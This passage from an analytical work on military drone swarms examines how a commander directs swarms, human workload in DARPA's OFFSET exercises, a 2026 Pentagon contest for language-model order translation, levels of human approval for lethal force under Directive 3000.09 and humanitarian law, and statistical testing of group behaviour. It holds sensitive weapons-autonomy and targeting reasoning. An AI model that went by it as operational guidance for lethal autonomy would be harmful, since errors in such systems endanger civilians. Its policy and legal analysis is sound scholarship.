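
### Search this valley but avoid the village

Kolling and colleagues sort the ways a person can influence a swarm into four types: choosing an algorithm, changing its parameters, marking the environment and steering a few leaders. A commander would give the order "search this valley but avoid the village" differently with each type.

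The commander chooses an algorithm by picking a behaviour, such as "spread out and cover this area", from a library, then draws the valley on a map and excludes the village. This takes only a few actions, but it requires a behaviour that accepts an area with a hole in it. Without one, the commander has to send the swarm past the village as a tight group and then order it to spread out at the right moment. People can learn to make such choices. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, participants chose between dispersing and gathering a simulated swarm among obstacles. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent.

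Changing parameters means adjusting the algorithm's settings, such as the spacing between drones, while it runs. Wassmuth and Blair's example of a swarm command, setting the swarm's density, is of this type. Suppose 100 drones search a 20-square-kilometre valley, at five drones per square kilometre, and the enemy shoots down 36. If the order fixed the density, the remaining 64 now cover only 12.8 square kilometres, whereas if it fixed the area, they still cover the whole valley, but at 3.2 drones per square kilometre. A commander who orders a swarm to "search this valley" probably cares more about the area, but a density setting would leave part of the valley unsearched after such losses.

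A spacing setting also applies everywhere, so it cannot protect the village. One simulated system in the survey addresses this by letting the operator mark regions as "hot" or "cold". But whether a drone responds to the marking depends on another parameter, its "conformity", so marking the village would not guarantee that drones avoid it.

Marking the environment works like the scent trails of ants. The commander places virtual marks on a shared map, with attractive ones across the valley and repellent ones on the village. The drones respond as if they had sensed the marks on the ground. The marks stay in place, so a drone that arrives late responds to them too. Kolling and colleagues report that operators have used this method to control up to 50,000 robots in simulation.

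Virtual scents often fade, however, so that old information loses its influence. If a mark loses half its strength every ten minutes, the one on the village has an eighth left after half an hour. A drone that weighs attraction against repulsion would also enter the village if something there attracted it strongly enough. An absolute prohibition therefore needs a separate boundary that the navigation software enforces regardless of the marks.

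To control a swarm through leaders, the commander steers a few drones up the valley and around the village, and the rest follow. The followers have no instruction to avoid the village, so if the swarm is a kilometre wide and a leader at its centre passes 300 metres from the village, one flank flies over the houses. Followers can either recognise a leader and copy its heading, or treat it as an ordinary neighbour and average its heading with the others'. In the experiments Kolling and colleagues review, copying the leader gave operators better control, but averaging worked better when the robots' sensing was poor.

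For this order, an algorithm that accepts the cut-out area looks best and leaders look worst. The experiments offer some support for choosing algorithms. Untrained people who selected behaviours for a simulated swarm did better at a foraging task than people who placed beacons to trigger the same behaviours. But *Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) found that simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open environments, although the operators adapted better to obstacles. So in an empty valley, the commander might do best to give one order and leave the swarm alone.

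A more complicated task may require the commander to split the swarm, with one group searching the woods and another watching the road. The span of control then limits the number of groups much as it limits the number of wingmen. *A review of human swarm interaction* lists how to command "swarms of swarms" from a distance as a problem that still needs research.

### What a summary hides

The commander also needs to know what the swarm is doing, but a hundred moving dots are hard to read. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment on how much position data an operator needs in a foraging task. Some displays showed every robot's position, and others showed only the swarm's centre and average direction. Operators performed about equally well with both, so a summary can be enough for steering.

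The swarm's average position and spread would not be enough for avoiding the village, because the commander couldn't tell from them whether any drones were above it. If the valley is treated as a line with the village in the middle, 50 drones could be a kilometre to the west and 50 a kilometre to the east, or all 100 could be spread evenly from 1.73 kilometres west to 1.73 kilometres east. In both cases, the average position is over the village and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is one kilometre. But if the village is half a kilometre wide, the first swarm has no drones above it and the second has about 14.

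The swarm should therefore report exceptions as well as the average. Each drone can compare its own position with the village boundary and send an alert if it crosses, which uses very little radio capacity. But no alert will arrive if the drone has the wrong position or has lost its radio, so a display is more useful if it also shows how many drones are reporting, for example "83 of 100 reporting, none over the village".

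Researchers cited by Kolling and colleagues could tell whether a swarm was flying in one direction or circling by looking only at how fast a small sample of its robots turned and how many neighbours each had. In another study, 16 people responded faster to changes in a swarm's speed, strength and spread when the interface combined sight, sound and touch.

### When a new order arrives too soon

A swarm needs time to settle after an order, and a second order that arrives before then can break it up. A commander who corrects a swarm that is drifting off course can therefore make things worse. Researchers call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone neglect benevolence, an idea that Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. For loyal wingmen, the usual assumption is that performance only declines when the aircraft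 are unattended.

If two drones fly at 20 metres a second and their compasses disagree by 40 degrees, they move apart at about 14 metres a second when ordered to fly north. If they also average their headings with their neighbours', the disagreement might halve every 10 seconds. In that case, with no cohesion rule, they would end up about 200 metres further apart and then fly in parallel.

Now suppose that the commander adjusts the heading slightly every 10 seconds. Each time, both drones turn to their own version of the new heading, which restores the full 40-degree difference between them. They drift about 100 metres further apart after each correction, or 600 metres in a minute. If their radios reach 500 metres, the drones lose contact within that minute, whereas they would have stayed in range after a single order.

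*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 21 people and 40 simulated robots. Participants guided the robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 targets. They could order a heading, which each robot received with a random error and then corrected by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. They could also switch on rules for separation and cohesion. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it together.

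Each person worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, orders took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and reports took 10 seconds to come back. The third had the same delays but added a display that predicted where the robots would be. Connectivity in the table is *λ*₂, the measure of how well a network is linked.

| Condition | Targets found | Orders given | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
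| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

People who had to wait for results gave fewer orders, and their swarms stayed better connected, but they did not find more targets. The delay made the search harder in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of waiting. The number of targets found also did not depend on how often people switched on the separation and cohesion rules. Kolling and colleagues later summarised the early research as showing that frequent orders lowered performance. This experiment supports that conclusion for cohesion, but not for the number of targets found.

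Waiting to send an order can also save time. Suppose a single drone flies towards a point 100 metres away and slows as it approaches, so that its speed per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance. As it sets off, the commander decides that it should stop at 60 metres instead. If the commander sends the new order immediately, the drone slows down early and takes about 41 seconds to get within a metre of the new point. If the commander waits, the drone reaches the 60-metre mark after about 9 seconds, and an order sent at that moment stops it there.

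The drones in a swarm pass their new positions at different times, so no single moment for sending a new command suits all of them, and the best compromise is hard to judge by eye. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that delaying a command can improve the result for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found experimentally that people could learn to approximate that moment, and that a display of how far the swarm had settled could help.

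Settling time sets a minimum interval between routine orders, but combat may require new orders sooner. If a swarm needs 40 seconds to settle and the enemy changes position every 30, the commander must either disturb the swarm before it settles or let it follow an outdated order. Software could hold back minor corrections until the swarm has settled, but it would have to immediately pass on an order to stop or leave the village.

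### From Perdix to OFFSET

The US military's test of 103 Perdix drones in 2016 is poor evidence of how well a person can command a swarm, because little is public about how the drones coordinated.

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) provides much better evidence. It held six field exercises at US Army sites built for training in urban combat. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the work of one team, led by Raytheon BBN. Over the programme, the team used about 200 real vehicles, both small drones and ground robots, which cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. It could add simulated vehicles, which the commander handled in the same way as the real ones.

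The commander gave orders as "tactics", which resemble the plays a pilot can call. These tactics included surveying a building, cordoning off an area, following another vehicle and exploring indoors. If the commander ordered a survey of a building, a central program called the dispatcher could choose nearby drones with the right cameras and send them instructions. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. The commander could also choose particular vehicles or a labelled group, which gave more control but took longer.

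The interface was a virtual reality headset with two hand controllers. It placed the commander inside a three-dimensional model of the town, like a sand table that the commander could turn, enlarge or shrink. The commander could see the sides of buildings, which a flat map doesn't show. Vehicles working on the same tactic appeared in the same shade and could be handled as one group. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its type, equipment, battery level, current task and whether it was still in contact. Sounds and spoken messages reported events such as the failure of a tactic.

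The team did much of the commanding before the mission, when it prepared a plan in several phases. The plan often began with surveys to gather information, continued with a search for an important target and ended with its capture. During the mission, the commander pressed a virtual button to release each phase and added new tactics as information came in.

Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. Some had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a vehicle until a "medic" revived it. In the final exercise, the mock enemy disabled so many vehicles so quickly that a person had to walk through the launch area with a reviving device. People also changed the drones' batteries, so the swarm needed several people to keep it running, even though only one commanded it.

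### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders during that exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Wearable sensors and a noise meter supplied data on mental effort, listening, speech and physical effort, and a computer model supplied the visual workload. An algorithm combined the five into a score every five seconds, with 60 or above counting as overload.

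Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable workload scores reached overload. Each score covers five seconds, so together they represent about 17 hours of command, including a little over half an hour of overload. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions. She and her colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 vehicles.

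The result is impressive because, as Adams told IEEE Spectrum, earlier research had found that workload rose with the number of ground robots and often reduced performance. But both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The visual score came from a model, although the task depended heavily on looking at a virtual town. The researchers had also trained the scoring algorithm on a different task, in which people supervised a simulated aircraft. A low average is also less reassuring if the half-hour of overload coincided with the most dangerous moments.

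OFFSET was also less of a swarm than its size suggests. The central dispatcher assigned many of the tasks, so the system was close to Scharre's central model, and the vehicles needed a clear line to a base station to stay in contact. The commander could inspect any vehicle individually, which made OFFSET an unusually large flock by Wassmuth and Blair's test of whether the members can be told apart. The experiment shows that an expert with a prepared plan and good links can direct about a hundred robots, but it leaves open whether the same person could command them through density and direction alone. The commander also used a virtual reality headset, which a pilot could not wear while flying the command aircraft.

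### Turning speech into orders for a swarm

The Pentagon's newest effort aims to remove the need for a headset and an expert. On 13 January 2026 its technology office, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), worked with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) to open a competition with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software must turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of mixed vehicles, according to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Competitors face increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one.

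Breaking Defense quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One places craft 1 to 5 in a slanting formation to the left. It addresses individual craft and would suit a flock. The other, which could apply to a swarm of any size, tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a named line.

Large language models are an obvious choice for the translation. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes two research systems, Word2Wave and OceanChat, that already turn a person's words into structured plans for underwater vehicles. If the commands are spoken, the system must also recognize the words correctly over the noise of battle.

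Most of what is known about the competitors comes from leaked documents and unnamed sources. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a successful bid led by Applied Intuition, which would supply the interface. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the system, and Noda AI would provide the software that controls the drones. An open version of an OpenAI model would translate spoken commands into digital instructions but would have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets, according to two of the newspaper's sources.

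The Decoder reports that Elon Musk's companies also joined the contest. Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

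The competition was supposed to last six months but was still open in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a 19 November announcement that the programme had moved forward. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that the entries went through live testing and that the Pentagon will publish the results when the contest ends. Until then, outsiders cannot judge how often the software misinterprets an order.

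A language model's mistakes can do harm even if it only translates, because the rest of the system treats the translation as the commander's order. "Avoid the village" might mean that the drones should not fly over it, film it or come within a kilometre of it. If the software misses the word "avoid", the village becomes part of the search area.

In DIU's announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the autonomous warfare group, says that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance that Breaking Defense quotes also requires a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Both would help a commander notice a mistake once the drones are moving, but neither provides a check on the translation before they start.

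The simplest check would be a read-back, as when a pilot repeats an instruction to air traffic control. The software would show the search area, the village boundary, the safety margin and the time limit on a map, and the commander would confirm them. A map is better than a spoken paraphrase because the same model might repeat its misunderstanding in fluent language. Separate, conventional software could then make sure no planned route crosses the boundary, but it could not detect a boundary drawn around the wrong village.

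Even a fairly accurate translator would need this check. If it gets 98 per cent of orders right and its errors are independent, a commander who gives 50 orders has a 64 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. A read-back that catches nine errors in ten reduces this to about 10 per cent. Each read-back takes a few seconds, which is reasonable before a search but too long when the commander wants the swarm to stop. An order to stop should take effect without confirmation, since stopping by mistake usually does less harm than carrying on by mistake.

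## Who authorises the use of force at each stage

When a commander orders a swarm to search a valley, allowing it to fire takes a separate decision. What that decision covers changes as the formation grows.

With shot approval, a person permits one attack on one target at that moment. With target approval, a person picks the target, and the software chooses the aircraft and when to fire. With area approval, a person sets an area, a time and a class of target, and the software picks individual targets within those limits.

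| | What the person decides | What the software decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot approval | Whether to fire now at this target | How to aim and guide the weapon | "Fire at that aircraft" |
| Target approval | Which target, or which particular group | Which aircraft attacks, when and how | "Destroy those four launchers" |
| Area approval | Where, for how long and against what class of target | Which individual targets to attack | "Destroy any launcher in this valley before noon" |

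At Woomera, the E-7A crew gave shot approval for the MQ-28's missile. In Wassmuth and Blair's story, the helicopter pilot also approves each shot, although she leads a dozen drones. If an armed swarm takes orders only about density or direction of attack, its commander can give little except area approval.

### How long a person has for each request

Suppose each aircraft sends one request to fire every five minutes, the rate used earlier for a pilot's questions, and a careful answer takes 20 seconds. That is enough time to look at the picture, check for civilians and friendly troops, and compare the target with the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). The last column of the table assumes that nobody should be busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

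| Aircraft | Time per request | Work for one person | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 s | 20% | 1 |
| 24 | 12.5 s | 160% | 3 |
| 100 | 3 s | 667% | 10 |

Ten people could divide up the job of approving the swarm's shots, but each would see only a tenth of them, so two might approve attacks on the same vehicle.

If the aircraft may fire only after a person agrees, an overloaded commander misses targets, but if they may fire unless a person objects, the commander lets through attacks that nobody has examined. If the commander had 30 seconds to object, as in one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, a hundred aircraft would have ten attacks awaiting a possible veto at any moment.

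The rate of one request every five minutes is an assumption, and real rates will range from none on a quiet patrol to a burst in an ambush. If the software merges duplicate requests, the number of targets matters more than the number of aircraft. For example, if a hundred drones find twelve vehicles in an hour, one person has an average of five minutes for each vehicle.

A swarm does not always need area approval, but the case for it is strong when there are very many targets or very little time. A missile flying at 800 metres a second and first seen 20 kilometres away arrives in 25 seconds, which is barely enough time to consider one request for approval carefully.

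### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it.

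A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank possible targets, and may time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a whole type of tank or aircraft.

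Under these definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks specific targets that a person has approved, while an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets within an approved area. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore be ordered to "destroy those four launchers", but "destroy any launcher in this valley" requires an autonomous one.

The department requires designers of both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

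The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, which is easier to check. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator.

Most autonomous weapons also have to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

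The department exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which presumably includes some kinds of jamming.

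"Operator-supervised" means operators can step in and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

### A wingman, a flock and a swarm under the directive

A wingman that fires only at aircraft its pilot has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The pilot can say "attack those two fighters" and leave the rest to the software. "Attack any fighter that enters this box" is just as quick to say, but it requires an autonomous mode, so the wingman then needs senior review. Even a pilot who plans to use that mode only rarely needs a reviewed wingman, because the exemption covers only weapons without an autonomous mode.

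Under US policy, the definitions also determine whether a wingman may attack after losing contact with its commander. A semi-autonomous wingman may finish an attack on a target the pilot has already selected but may not choose a new one. An autonomous wingman that has passed review may keep choosing targets within its limits. If it can no longer stay within those limits, it would normally have to stop or ask the operator, but without a link it can only stop.

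The helicopter pilot's flock is semi-autonomous, because the drones propose targets and she selects them. If she let the drones shoot down incoming missiles without asking while she supervised, the exemption for defending crewed aircraft would probably apply. It would not apply if she let the pistol-armed drone shoot the gun's crew without asking, because the exemption does not cover attacks on people. It also would not clearly cover an attack on a radar several kilometres ahead that had not yet guided anything at the helicopter.

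Selecting targets may also mean little in a large flock. A pilot with 24 aircraft would have only 12.5 seconds per request and might do little more than accept a list the software has already ranked. Under the directive, that pilot would still have selected the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring the ranking software under review as well as the drones, which seems right for a flock, where the ranking may largely determine the outcome.

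A swarm that attacks under area approval is autonomous by definition, and the department may build and field it after both reviews. A swarm of unarmed decoys falls outside the directive, and a swarm that only jams may be exempt, so commanding a formation as a whole doesn't necessarily mean handing over decisions to kill.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could be very wide, because a swarm on its way to a target could count as defending itself against every enemy aircraft, radar or vehicle that threatened it. But someone has to be able to stop each attack before it causes unacceptable damage, and one person could hardly do that if a hundred drones started an attack every three seconds. The swarm would then be operator-supervised only in design, and the reviewers would have good reason to refuse the exemption.

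### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. No new text appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 wording is still the best available guide, though a revision could change the exemptions or the boundary between target and area approval.

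The 2023 text of the directive already requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI and refers to the department's ethical principles for AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates its case in claiming that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

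The memorandum also affects whether suppliers can withhold permission. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the AI firm Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Mondaq reports that contracts must include clauses preventing any company from blocking or disabling an AI system that national security agencies rely on. A supplier of mission autonomy could therefore not reserve a veto over area approval.

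Other official guidance points towards less human approval. In April the Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried the account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and it suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two can both be true, because the doctrine's chapter concerns the future and the official was describing current practice, so the official's statement gives no assurance about a swarm fielded in ten years.

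The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, made a rare check on practice by surveying officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The ten were drawn from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest. The guidelines are also separate from Directive 3000.09, but a reviewer who makes monitoring a condition of approving a swarm still needs to know that it will happen.

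### Legal duties when nobody picks the target

Whatever its category under US policy, an attack must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Three duties matter most here.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

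The legal duties that govern an attack fall on people, because software cannot bear them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places most of the duties of precaution on those who plan or decide on an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense similarly requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

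With shot approval, the person who agrees to the attack has a particular target to examine and carries much of the duty to judge whether the attack is legal. With area approval, nobody examines each target, so the commander who sets the limits must judge beforehand whether every attack those limits allow would be legal. The planners who wrote the rules and whoever can still stop the swarm help with that judgement.

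How often the software attacks the wrong vehicle depends heavily on the area. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In a valley with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it would pick on average 9.5 launchers and 10 lorries, so more than half its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. At a fenced launch site with 10 launchers and 20 lorries, only about 2 per cent of its attacks would do so. A commander who knew these figures and still chose the valley would have failed in the duty of distinction before any drone took off.

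The time limit matters for proportionality. If civilian cars pass a launcher at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one passing is 10 per cent within a minute, 39 per cent within five minutes and 95 per cent within half an hour. A commander who checked the road before approving the use of force knows very little about what is on it by the end of a half-hour window.

Swarm commanders also have to judge the attacks as a group. If each strike independently has a 2 per cent chance of harming a civilian, forty strikes have a 55 per cent chance of harming at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55). A sensible area approval therefore limits the number of attacks as well as the place, time and class of target. The limit has to apply to the whole swarm, but drones that have lost contact with each other cannot keep a shared count. Dividing the permitted attacks among the drones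 before launch solves this, though it leaves some weapons unused.

Software can help with a rule such as "hold fire if anyone is within 100 metres of the launcher". This protects bystanders but does not assess proportionality. A launcher is a much more valuable target while it threatens an approaching raid than after the raid has left, but the rule sets the same distance in both cases. Setting the distance for the least valuable case is safer, but it rules out some lawful attacks.

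It can still be hard to hold any one person responsible. Suppose a drone hits a bus. The commander set reasonable limits, the operator could not see that drone, and the reviewers relied on sound tests. The state may be responsible for the attack even if no individual was careless enough to be punished. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability and whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires.

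### Are limits set beforehand a form of human control?

Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is over whether approving an area counts as human control. According to the Associated Press, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he can see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. But he said people would need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". On this view, people control the weapon by deciding where it may act and making sure it stays there. The directive's requirement about time and area is based on the same idea.

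Authorising force by area and time has a precedent in artillery. An officer who orders a barrage on a hillside approves where and when to fire without picking out individual soldiers. Supporters of this approach can add that approving each shot is worth little when a commander has three seconds per request. A commander who spent an hour choosing a small area and a short time may have exercised more judgement than one who approved a hundred shots in five minutes.

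The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. It has urged states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It has also warned that the rules protecting civilians are hard to comply with because the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

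Critics can answer the artillery comparison by pointing out that the officer chose the target area and so knows roughly where the shells will land. A commander who gives area approval may not know which target the swarm will strike, or when and where. The commander also cannot know whether the soldiers beside a launcher have started to surrender. A boundary confines the strikes to the valley, but people may have entered the valley since the commander drew the boundary.

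Supporters' best answer is that a commander doesn't need to know which of a hundred drones will attack which launcher if every drone reliably stays within the boundary, attacks only launchers and stops at noon. An auction might divide the targets differently on each run while all three limits hold every time. A person may also have less information than the swarm, and a pilot who fires at a radar contact 80 kilometres away can't see anyone surrender either.

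This answer works better for some swarms than for others. Software on each drone can check a boundary or a deadline, even if the swarm's overall movement is hard to foresee. A limit such as "attack only launchers" is harder to enforce because it depends on recognising the target, and an enemy can try to fool that recognition. Limits on the swarm as a whole, such as the number of attacks on one site, are harder still to enforce, particularly if the drones coordinate only by reacting to their neighbours. Such a swarm comes closest to the unpredictable weapons that the ICRC wants to ban.

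The two sides are close on some weapons. The ICRC's position allows predictable weapons that attack equipment under restrictions, which could probably include a supervised swarm that shoots down missiles over open sea. They disagree most about weapons that target people. The critics have the better argument there, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded after the commander sets the limits, and a class such as "armed men" is much easier to confuse with civilians than a missile launcher is.

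Area approval can give humans real control over attacks on equipment if the area is small and well known, the time is short, the targets are distinctive and somebody can still call off the attack. Jamming could make it impossible to call off the attack, so a commander who expects to lose contact should set tighter limits, although that is also when military planners most want the swarm to act alone.

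### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument for lethal autonomous weapons but not on whether it should be legally binding.

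Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and any one of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, even though it is at war and relies heavily on drones.

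The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

They agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. A binding protocol remains possible, but the conference did not mandate negotiations on one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while noting that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. A News reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

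States have taken a modest step from discussing the subject to developing a text, but they have left open the question that divides them most. Until at least 2028, an armed flock or swarm will probably operate under existing humanitarian law and national policies such as Directive 3000.09, with no dedicated treaty on how much a commander may approve at once. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Such a process would not need consensus, but the resulting treaty would bind the United States and Russia only if they joined.

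## Testing aircraft that act as a group

Senior Pentagon officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before the military can field them. A thousand successful flights by one drone would give these officials little evidence about how a hundred behave together, because some faults appear only when aircraft interact. Two drones that each avoid obstacles perfectly can still turn into the same gap. In the earlier ridge example, two drones searched the same ground even though each followed the auction's rules.

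The number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, affects the risk of such faults as well as the pilot's workload. Suppose that on each flight, every pair has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous encounter.

| Aircraft | Pairs | Chance of a dangerous encounter per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.006% |
| 24 | 276 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.8% |

If any two drones in a swarm of a hundred can interact, a defect between pairs that would occur once in about 17,000 flights of four wingmen would affect one swarm flight in 21. The number of pairs grows more slowly if each drone interacts only with its neighbours. With six neighbours each, a hundred drones form 300 interacting pairs at any moment. But some faults occur only when three aircraft interact, and a hundred aircraft form 161,700 groups of three.

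Identical drones with the same software are interchangeable, so testers don't have to fly every pair. They still have to cover the ways drones can meet, including different speeds, angles, delays and lost messages.

### Thirty thousand clean runs

Even a perfect test record only limits how high the failure rate could be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

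*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that a formation fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or eight years at ten runs a day. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

Published experiments are far smaller. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tests language models that manage ten simulated drones, with ten runs for each combination of model and task. Ten successes out of ten would still be compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. Every run started from the same conditions in calm weather, so more runs of the same kind would provide no evidence about how the system performs in wind.

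The formula requires independent trials, but aircraft in one formation are rarely independent. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight F-22s whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. All eight had the same fault, so flying eight aircraft gave no more protection against it than flying one.

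A flight by a hundred drones counts as one trial of their group behaviour. Three hundred such flights add up to 30,000 drone flights, but even if the swarm never fails, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

### Looking for failures in simulation

Only simulation makes 30,000 group runs affordable, and it lets engineers repeat a failure exactly. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) uses a simulator in which a group of 34 drones can lose half its messages and up to three quarters of its members. When the researchers repeated 1,920 earlier runs, they got identical results. If a repeated run ends differently after an engineer changes the code, the change must be the cause.

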